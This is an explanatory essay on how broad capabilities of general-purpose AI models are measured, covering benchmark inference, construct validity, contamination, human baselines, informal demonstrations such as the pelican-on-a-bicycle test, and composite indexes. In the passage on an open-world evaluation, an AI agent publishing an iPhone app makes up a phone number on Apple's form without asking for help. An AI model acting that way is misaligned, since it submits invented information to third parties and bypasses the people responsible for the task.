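# How to measure the broad capabilities of general-purpose AI models

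## What it means to measure a broad capability

A general-purpose AI model is a machine-learning system that people use for many different tasks without building a new system for each one. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text; a vision-language model also takes in images. The same model may draft a letter, find the error in a computer program, add up a column of figures and explain a poem. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, contrast such models with single-purpose ones, which developers train for one well-defined task, such as playing the board game Go. They admit that the border is not precise. The distinction matters for measurement because evaluators can judge a Go program by whether it wins its games, but must first decide what to test in a model that has no particular job.

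Developers, buyers and regulators mostly want to know about a model's capability, meaning what it can do across a range of tasks. Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from the model's answers to particular questions. Each question or problem in a test is called an item, for instance "What is 47 + 38?". A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A hundred such sums, scored by the share of correct answers, would make a small benchmark.

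### What a score of 80 can mean

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 additions of two-digit numbers, each with four answer options, and a model gets 80 right. If the questions are a random sample of such additions and the model has not seen them before, its score estimates the share of all such questions it would get right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so that share is probably between 72% and 88%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls this step a generalization inference and gives three conditions under which it holds: the items are independent of the model (so nobody may train the model on them), they all come from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

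"This model can add" is a larger claim, and very different models could get the same score of 80. One has a general method for adding and makes occasional mistakes. Another cannot add, but its training data happened to contain 73 of the questions with their answers. It reproduces those answers and guesses at random among the four options for the other 27, which gets it about seven more right. A third works out only the last digit of the sum and picks an option that ends in it. If 60 of the questions have just one such option and the other 40 have two, it gets all of the 60 and about half of the 40 right.

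Further testing can separate these models if it changes both the questions and the answer format. On 100 new questions in the same format, the model with stored answers drops to about 25, the score expected from guessing among four options. The last-digit model still scores about 80, as does the model that can add. The last-digit shortcut fails only when the testers remove the answer options and ask for the whole sum.

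Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it equally fits a contrived rival, on which emeralds first examined after some future date will be blue. Similarly, several descriptions of what a model does can agree on every scored item but make different predictions about the next case outside the test. Reynolds points out that more items of the same kind may not help, since a thousand more addition questions with four answer options would still fit the method and the shortcut equally well. Even so, researchers often report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes.

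Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that keeps the two apart. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks and leave open whether a model is an agent in any serious sense. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, and "would" includes cases that nobody has tested.

The definition also allows for a model that can do something but fails the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a creature does when prompted, from competence, which is its underlying knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness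 had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one chimpanzee sign language, but he never acquired its grammar.

A model can also lose marks for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. One that can add will still be marked wrong if it writes "eighty-five" when the scoring program accepts only "85". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about a fifth require a specific output format. The wording of the prompt, any hidden instructions and the procedure for choosing each next word can also change the result. A score therefore describes a model's performance under particular conditions. Unless those conditions are reported, it is hard to tell whether a high score shows ability or a low score shows a lack of it.

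### A range of tasks with no list

A teacher can estimate how much of a dictionary a child can spell by testing 100 entries picked at random. The random draw makes the sample fair, but it requires a list to draw from, and there is no complete list of tasks for general-purpose models. People keep finding new uses for these models, and there is no agreed way to count the existing ones, so writing a letter could count as one task or a thousand.

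Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the ideal into a formula. They define the generality of a model M as

E(M) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q [ f(t) ],

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is a probability distribution over a set of tasks that may be infinite. In words, generality is average performance, with each task weighted by its share of the whole. All the trouble sits in Q. Take a model that scores 90% on writing tasks and 40% on spatial ones. If writing makes up four fifths of the tasks, its average is 80%. If writing makes up one fifth, the average is 50%, and nothing about the model has changed.

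Dhar and colleagues consider it a strength that their definition assumes no fixed list of core tasks and requires only a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing. But a sample has to be representative of something, so the definition still depends on Q. They also concede that an average would not be enough even if everyone agreed on Q. Two models can have the same mean while one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

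In practice, benchmark makers have often chosen tasks that were readily available. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tests. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then cut them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. Raji and colleagues compare the result to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They conclude that no dataset can measure general capability and that benchmarks should keep to concrete, well-scoped tasks.

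Others think narrow tests are not enough. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes language models as "everything systems". People reasonably want to know what such systems are good for in general, although the paper finds that general evaluations do not show this. Freiesleben and Zezulka defend capability tests on similar grounds. They argue that because nobody can build a separate test for every use, a score at a middling level of abstraction would be worth having, provided that its users state the assumptions behind it and accept that wider claims need more support. The museum argument does refute any claim to have covered everything, but it is much weaker against a claim about, say, adding whole numbers of up to ten digits, because a tester can define that range and sample from it.

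### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem in testing intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. They call such a target a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The hundred additions have good construct validity as a test of two-digit addition but very little as a test of mathematical reasoning. There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and a test may do well on one and badly on another.

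One requirement is content validity, which means that the test covers the ability it is meant to measure and little else. An arithmetic test falls short if it leaves out subtraction, or if it wraps sums in long stories and so partly tests reading. Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence of the ability to do sums with large and awkward numbers.

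Another part is agreement with related tests. A test's scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks, using the results of 53 models. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks that shared a label. The labels may be poor, or the abilities may rise together from weaker models to stronger ones, in which case even good tests would rank the models alike. These correlations can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it measures.

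A score can also be used to predict outcomes outside the test, and this use matters most to anyone about to rely on a model. Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant text. A company builds the model into a research tool with its own search function, lawyers check what the tool produces, and clients bear the consequences. Evidence about the model's benchmark answers is not yet evidence about the memo the lawyers have checked. Even good studies of each stage may be hard to combine, because they measured different things under different conditions.

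### Contamination, saturation and human baselines

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It probably affected GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, since Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar questions. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous quantities of text and popular test questions circulate widely. The match also doesn't have to be exact. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Melanie Mitchell notes that a model can piece together an answer from similar questions without having the general ability the question is meant to test. Searching the training data for an item's exact wording would miss such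 cases.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. A classic example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, of which current methods read about 99.87% correctly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) test whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is larger than the error expected from a limited number of items. They found high or very high crowding among the top models' scores on 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined. Their index measures crowding at any score level, so on some of the 29 the leading models may be stuck well short of full marks, which they call stagnation. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. If a test is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

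It also differs from reaching human level, because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that all outscore people. To compare models with people, testers need a human baseline, which is the scores of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions. For example, 50 adults might do the hundred additions on paper with no time limit. The conditions matter a lot because a score of 80 looks poor compared with those adults' scores, but might look good if the same adults had only two seconds per question.

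Published baselines seldom include this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the reports behind 101 benchmarks for vision-language models. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that comparisons between people and AI mean little without more careful baselines. When a model is described as "superhuman" at something, readers therefore often know almost nothing about the people it was compared with.

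### Tasks from psychology

A cognitive task is a psychology task that researchers design to isolate one mental ability, usually by comparing matched conditions. For example, researchers show infants a floating object and a supported one. A difference in how long the infants look at each suggests what they expect of gravity.

Mitchell illustrates what the comparison adds with Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 many experts believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using facial cues to tell when to stop tapping. He would have scored very well on a benchmark of a hundred sums if a questioner who knew the answers had stood in front of him each time. The testers used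 essentially the same method as Pfungst when they removed the answer options from the last-digit model, and this method depends on someone suspecting the right shortcut.

The eight cases that follow raise the questions of why impressive demonstrations are so hard to turn into numbers, what tasks from cognitive science add to ordinary benchmarks, and whether a machine should make the mistakes that people make. The cases begin with informal demonstrations, in which someone asks a model for a drawing and judges the result by eye. They then cover scores that combine many benchmarks, psychology experiments, intelligence-test batteries, and scales that rate how much of each ability an item demands. The last three cases are about error: visual illusions, verbal trick questions, and the comparison of machine mistakes with human ones.

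## Informal demonstrations: GPT-4's unicorn and the pelican on a bicycle

In an informal demonstration, someone gives a model an unusual task and judges the model's abilities from the output. This requires no benchmark and may take only a few minutes. In one of the best-known examples, Microsoft researchers tried out GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, in 2023.

### The unicorn's missing horn

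*A test of artificial intelligence*, Eisenstein's 2023 feature in *Nature*, describes how the team gave GPT-4 dozens of varied challenges. For example, they asked it to write mathematical proofs in the style of Shakespeare and to find its way around a virtual map by following written instructions. They also asked for code that would draw a unicorn, and the resulting drawing was a loose assortment of geometric shapes. The researchers then changed the code heavily, deleting the horn, and asked GPT-4 to revise it so that it drew a complete unicorn. GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place.

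Sébastien Bubeck, one of the researchers, argued that to repair the drawing, GPT-4 had to work out which part of the altered code drew the head, decide where the horn should sit and which way it should point, and then change the code to match. He thought this required some concept of a unicorn's anatomy, and he called it "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. The team titled its paper *Sparks of artificial general intelligence*, after the common term for AI that can take on a broad range of problems.

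The repair is better evidence than the first drawing. GPT-4 could have drawn a unicorn by reproducing code from its training data, but that code would help less with a program the researchers had just rewritten. Pfungst similarly tested Clever Hans by changing the conditions so that a suspected shortcut would stop working. Still, one correct repair is limited evidence. Asking for the same repair 20 times would show how often GPT-4 gets it right. Asking it to restore an invented animal with a horn on its tail would show whether it could follow a new anatomy or could only place horns on heads. "Undeniable" is therefore too strong, although the repair counts against the view that GPT-4 could only reproduce its training data.

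Melanie Mitchell objected that nobody could reproduce the experiments. She told Eisenstein that it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested and how OpenAI had trained it. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the test on the same model or check whether its training data contained similar drawings or repairs. Some researchers also found that later versions of GPT-4 performed quite differently from earlier ones. If GPT-4 failed a repeat of the unicorn test, the first result might have been a fluke, or OpenAI might simply have changed the model.

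Observers can also read too much into what a program produces. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychoanalyst. It asked stock open-ended questions and gave automatic replies to certain keywords, yet some users talked to it as though it were human. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, had persuaded him that it was sentient. Bubeck's test is less exposed to the ELIZA effect than a conversation is, because anyone can check whether the horn is on the unicorn's head. But observers may still read too much into the drawing if they infer from a well-placed horn that the model has a concept of anatomy.

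### Twenty-one problems that GPT-4 failed

A few months later, the same method led Arkoudas (2023) to the opposite view. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, he gave the model 21 simple reasoning problems. He had made up most of them and altered the others so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognize them. GPT-4 solved none, and he concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

Many of the failures are easy to follow. When he asked GPT-4 to choose two numbers from a given range and multiply them, it chose 1405 and 1421 and gave the product as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. He told it that a woman named Mable had a pulse of 75 at 9 a.m. and died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say for certain. He also asked how many subsets of a set of eleven even numbers add up to 37. None do, because even numbers never add up to an odd one, but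 GPT-4 answered that there were four. When he asked to see them, it listed subsets that contained 9, 21, 27 and 35, which were not in the set.

Another problem concerned a mathematical graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. A graph is complete if every pair of points has a line between them. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to color six points red or green so that no line joined two points of the same color, which was impossible for the graph he had chosen. GPT-4 wrongly said the graph was complete and then offered a two-color solution. But when he asked what it knew about complete graphs, it correctly said that one with n points needs n colors. An examiner who saw only the wrong coloring would not have known that GPT-4 could state the rule it had failed to apply.

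This is why he thinks testers have to read a model's explanations. He takes reasoning to mean deriving the right answer for the right reasons, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has done so. He also anticipates the objection that people make mistakes too, and answers that a careless person who miscounts will usually notice and correct the error, whereas GPT-4 contradicted itself and kept making the same mistakes when he questioned it. He therefore treats the errors as evidence about GPT-4's competence and not just its performance.

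Arkoudas replies to the charge of cherry-picking that looking for failures is legitimate, and suggests that "lemon-picking" might be a better word. If a buyer finds that a car has a flat tire, the dealer can't answer by pointing out that the other three are fine. This is a good argument against a claim of reliability. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that GPT-4 always multiplies correctly. But 21 failures don't show that GPT-4 could never reason, and Arkoudas himself grants it "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance".

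He distinguishes two claims about GPT-4. The first is that engineers, doctors and scientists could use it as a ready-made reasoning component. The failures he reports are strong evidence against this, since such a component has to solve easy problems every time. The second is that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person. Testing this would require a human baseline, but he reports no human scores on the 21 problems. He also says that most people reason poorly without training, which makes their likely scores harder to guess.

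Bubeck's success and Arkoudas's failures are compatible, because GPT-4 could do some things that seem to require reasoning, but nobody could rely on it to do others. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that she might not speak of "understanding" even if a model did the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. Neither demonstration shows how often GPT-4 succeeded, or on which kinds of task.

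Lists of failures can also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter article on OpenAI's o1 models, reports that o1-preview solved every text-based reasoning puzzle the author had used in earlier articles, including one about whether 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters. The author then found it surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 would fail. This doesn't refute Arkoudas, who limited his verdict to GPT-4 and held that each system needs its own examination.

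### The case for demonstrations

New tasks help to avoid contamination, because a tester who invents a problem today can be fairly confident that no developer has trained a model on it. Contamination matters more for successes than for failures, since having seen the answers could explain why GPT-4 did well but would hardly explain why it failed 21 times. A task can also be only partly new. The researchers' altered code may have been unlike anything online, but there were already unicorns and drawing programs online.

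Demonstrations can also show breadth that a fixed test would miss. Few benchmark designers would think to include a proof in the style of Shakespeare or a damaged drawing of a unicorn. Designers also tend to avoid tasks that are long, expensive or hard to grade automatically. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that leaving out such tasks can make benchmarks understate what models can do. They recommend adding a small number of long, realistic tasks and having experts read the records of what the model did.

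In their own example, an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate a computer, had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, prepare a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received.

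The records showed problems that would not have shown up in a pass mark. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up without asking for help. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the whole run cost about $1,000, with only $25 spent on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent on the agent's repeated checks for a reply from Apple.

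A single run like this shows that an agent can publish an app under favorable conditions, which is useful to know if App Store operators need to prepare for a flood of apps published by agents. It doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, or whether another model would do better. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit and say that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's.

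### Why a demonstration is hard to turn into a number

Turning the unicorn or the 21 problems into a success rate would require the number of successes, the number of attempts, and the wider set of tasks the rate applies to. Demonstrations usually leave all three undefined.

Arkoudas wrote or selected his 21 problems himself and did not sample them from a larger collection, so the score of 0 out of 21 applies only to those problems. If he had drawn them at random from a large collection, 21 failures would have been strong evidence that the model could solve no more than about 13% of it, because a model that could solve more would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05).

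The number of attempts is often missing as well. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one good result in 20 attempts. A reader who sees only the good result can't tell this model from one that succeeds nearly every time. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend accompanying the best result, where possible, with the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts.

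Choosing tasks after seeing the results causes a similar problem, even if the tester tries each task only once. Suppose two people give a model 50 tasks and it succeeds on 25. If one writes an article about ten of the successes and the other writes about ten of the failures, every example will be genuine, but the articles will give opposite impressions of the model. Bubeck's team did report some failures, including a Sudoku puzzle that GPT-4 could not solve. However, readers can't calculate a success rate from a mixture of examples unless the testers list everything they tried.

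Even with a full list, someone has to decide what counts as a success, such as whether a unicorn made of rough shapes passes. Kapoor and colleagues describe a case in which a group of AI agents spent about $20,000 writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw something well below what a competent engineer would produce. They disagreed because nobody had settled beforehand whether the test was for a working program or a good one.

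The examiner also affects the result, so when they reword prompts or give feedback, the score measures the person and the model together. On a question about information theory, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer while quoting a formula that contradicted it. Arkoudas pointed out the contradiction, and GPT-4 corrected itself. A strict marker would call this a failure and a lenient one might give half credit, but the correction depended on an examiner who already knew the answer. A Bank for International Settlements bulletin on GPT-4 makes the related point that rewording prompts and giving feedback teach users how to get the answer they want.

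Finally, Arkoudas warns that OpenAI might replace GPT-4 with a new version at any time, and that even one version can answer the same question differently on different runs. When he asked it to count the negation signs in a logical formula that had 27, it answered 28, and later attempts gave widely different numbers, including 50 and 54. Researchers can account for this random variation by repeating a test many times, but only while the same version remains available.

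### A pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, has a test that avoids some of these difficulties. He gives each new model the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) files describe a picture as text, for example by giving the position and radius of a circle, so a language model can draw one by writing code. Willison (2026) explains in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that he chose the prompt because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and pelicans can't ride bicycles. He also joked that there was "zero chance" any AI lab would train for it.

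Because Willison gives every model the same prompt, he can't choose a task to suit the model. He also publishes the drawings, so readers can judge them for themselves. But the test is still one item, usually with one drawing per model and setting, and he has no fixed scoring rule. Failures are also hard to score. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its entire allowance of 128,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) at its highest reasoning setting and drew nothing. At the next setting down, it drew a good pelican for less than six cents. Willison (2026) reports both results in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, his collected posts on the test, but there is no rule for combining them into one score.

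For a long time the drawings roughly tracked the quality of the models. Willison's first pelicans, from October 2024, were junk, and later ones were generally much better. More recently, Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral, drew a terrible pelican, and its successor, Large 4, drew a good one. The two models scored 9 and 38 on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But this kind of agreement is easy to get, because almost any skill that improves from one generation of models to the next will seem to track general quality. A harder test is whether the drawings can be used to rank two models released at the same time.

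That comparison came on April 16, 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) ran a compressed version of the Qwen model, a file of about 21 gigabytes, on his own computer. It drew a bicycle with a correctly shaped frame. Opus 4.7, a much larger commercial model, got the frame wrong, then got it wrong in a different way when he tried again at its highest thinking level.

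He briefly suspected that Alibaba had trained Qwen for the pelican test, so he used a secret backup prompt, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because its code contained the comment "Sunglasses on flamingo!", a reason nobody would have written into a scoring rule beforehand.

Willison very much doubted that the small Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus. He concluded that the loose connection between the test's results and a model's usefulness no longer held, though he had always meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. Qwen's drawings may have been good by luck, or the model may have been better at this kind of picture. The flamingo makes luck a little less likely, but two prompts are too few to tell. Either way, ranking the two models by their pelicans would have misled anyone who wanted to know which was more capable.

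Having another model compare the drawings in pairs could make the test more systematic. In the conference talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison turned such comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rate players from their wins and losses. This costs little and replaces one person's impressions with a repeatable procedure. But the ranking depends on which drawings are paired and which model judges them, and it still covers only drawings of pelicans on bicycles.

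### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

As the test became famous, people asked whether AI labs were training their models to do well on it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a lab that did so would get caught, because he would ask for other creatures on other vehicles and see much worse drawings. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimized for SVG art. A few months later, Jeff Dean of Google posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle. The video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car, so it is at least as consistent with an effort to improve such drawings in general as with one aimed at pelicans.

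Castillo (2026) tested this suspicion in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts with almost the same wording, including the famous pelican on a bicycle. He gave each prompt three times to seven models from different labs, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. When a model returned no usable picture, he asked again, and he recorded only 11 such retries.

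Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and the drawing's score was the average of the three ratings. Castillo reasoned that if a lab had trained a model for the prompt, the model's pelicans, bicycles or pelicans on bicycles should be better than expected from the rest of its drawings.

The simple rankings gave no sign of this. Pelicans came sixth out of eight animals, bicycles fifth out of six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd out of 48 combinations. But a pelican on a bicycle may just be hard to draw. If a lab trained a model to draw one, the model could improve a lot and still draw it less well than a cat on a skateboard.

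To allow for difficulty, he fitted a regression, a statistical model that splits each score into several parts. In simplified form it was

score = lab + combination + a × pelican + b × bicycle + c × (pelican on bicycle) + error.

The "lab" term is the lab's general level, and the "combination" term is how well the labs as a whole draw that animal on that vehicle. "Pelican" equals 1 if the prompt asks for a pelican and 0 otherwise, and the other two labels work the same way. The numbers a, b and c differ for each lab and measure how much better than expected the lab draws pelicans, bicycles and the exact combination of the two.

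Suppose the average score for a pelican on a bicycle is 3.0, and one lab usually scores half a point above average. The regression would predict a score of 3.5 for that lab. If its pelicans on bicycles averaged 4.2, the extra 0.7 would be a sign of special treatment. The regression would use the lab's other drawings to attribute the extra to pelicans, bicycles or the combination.

There were 21 tests, covering three effects for each of seven labs. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, none of them close to statistical significance. The bicycle effects ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the exact combination, the largest positive effect was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its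 p-value is below 0.05.

Only Gemini's bicycle effect met that standard, with a p-value of 0.022. Someone who had tested only Gemini's bicycles could have reported this as a discovery. But 21 tests at the 0.05 level will produce about one false alarm on average even if no lab has done anything special. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides 0.05 by 21 and so requires a p-value below about 0.002, which is far lower than Gemini's.

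The lack of a clear effect doesn't show that no lab gave the prompt special treatment. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extended about 0.6 points either way on average. A lab would gain half a point if training raised all three ratings by one in half of its drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, and the experiment could easily miss that. (Gemini's smaller bicycle effect could still reach significance because some intervals were narrower than average. Each lab made 24 drawings of bicycles but only three of the exact combination.)

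The regression also can't show whether all seven labs trained for the pelican equally, because it compares each lab with the average lab. Equal training would have raised the combination's average score, and the regression can't distinguish that from the combination being easy. The low rank of 42nd makes a large shared boost less likely, but the combination might have ranked last without such training.

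Castillo did not check whether Luna, the judge, would give the same drawing the same score twice. Erratic ratings could have hidden a real effect. Luna also belongs to the same family of models as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models it judged. If Luna's scores favored Terra's style, all of Terra's drawings would probably score higher, which is less of a problem because the regression compares drawings from the same lab.

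He also examined a popular theory that models had memorized one particular picture. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, which was true of no other combination. But 60% of all the drawings faced right, including 81% of those with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans. A heron on a bicycle faced right in 19 of 21 drawings, and a pelican on a scooter in 20. With 48 combinations, it isn't surprising that all the drawings for one of them faced right.

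The experiment cost about $80. It replaced an argument about a few striking pictures with a test that had named model versions, a fixed set of prompts, a known number of attempts and an estimate of the error. It also revealed problems that a casual tester might miss. Some models interpreted "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it, and 25 of the 168 plane drawings contained no recognizable vehicle. In a short post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) called the work excellent and his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

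The pelican test began as a playful way to compare models, but Castillo's experiment tested only whether labs had favored one prompt. The result doesn't show how capable a model is, because a lab can train a weak model on pelicans or build a very capable one without having heard of the test. Averaging each model's 144 drawings wouldn't show which model was more capable either, because it would measure skill at drawing animals on vehicles in SVG. Castillo also points out that his experiment can't distinguish a lab that trained on SVG drawing in general from one whose model is simply good. Google is the only lab that Willison knows to have invested in SVG specifically.

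In October 2026 Willison ran the prompt on Anthropic's new Claude Haiku 5.5. At the highest setting, the model began its written reasoning by calling this "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". The prompt was clearly no longer new to the model, though that doesn't prove Anthropic trained it to pass the test. He therefore also asked for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. He has published that prompt too, so later models may recognize it.

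## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Willison's pelican test covers a single task. To cover more, testers run a model on many benchmarks and combine the scores into one number, called a composite index. An index makes models easy to compare, but its makers have to decide which benchmarks to include and how much each should count.

### From GLUE to the current indexes

GLUE, an early index of this kind, appeared in 2018 and averaged scores on nine English-language tasks. Within about a year, the best models had passed its human baseline. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, and models passed its human baseline by early 2021. Later benchmarks were much broader. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, from 2022, collected 204 tasks from hundreds of contributors. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in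 2020, and GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023. Researchers picked out 23 BIG-bench tasks on which models still did worse than people, but models soon did well on most of those too. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

An index built from a fixed set of tests doesn't stay useful for long. The testing company Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests. Epoch AI keeps the old tests and uses a statistical model to link them to the new ones.

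### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four groups, each weighted 25%. The table gives the size and weight of each test, as listed in the company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. "Private" means that the questions or the answers are secret.

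| Group | Test | What the model has to do | Items | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete linked tasks from long office projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real programs well enough for their maintainers to accept | 132 | 15% | Yes |
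| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

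Private tests make up 60% of the weight, three times their share at the start of September. Keeping the items secret makes it harder for a lab to train on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for errors. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from the new version: GDPval-AA (work tasks from 44 occupations), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (questions about long documents). It had already removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models had saturated it.

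At the launch of version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Opus 5.5 came first on three of the individual tests, Astra on two, and four other models on one each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 46 points overall.

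### What a one-point lead is worth

Opus 5.5's lead over Astra depends on the weights. Opus did better on FrontierCode (46% against 42%) and HLE-Diamond (68% against 64%), while Astra did better on the physics problems in CritPt (72% against 61%). Suppose a physics laboratory cares more about physics. It cuts FrontierCode's weight from 15% to 10% and HLE-Diamond's from 10% to 5%, and raises CritPt's from 10% to 20%. The new totals are

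Opus 5.5: 58 − 0.05 × 46 − 0.05 × 68 + 0.10 × 61 = 58.4

Astra: 57 − 0.05 × 42 − 0.05 × 64 + 0.10 × 72 = 58.9

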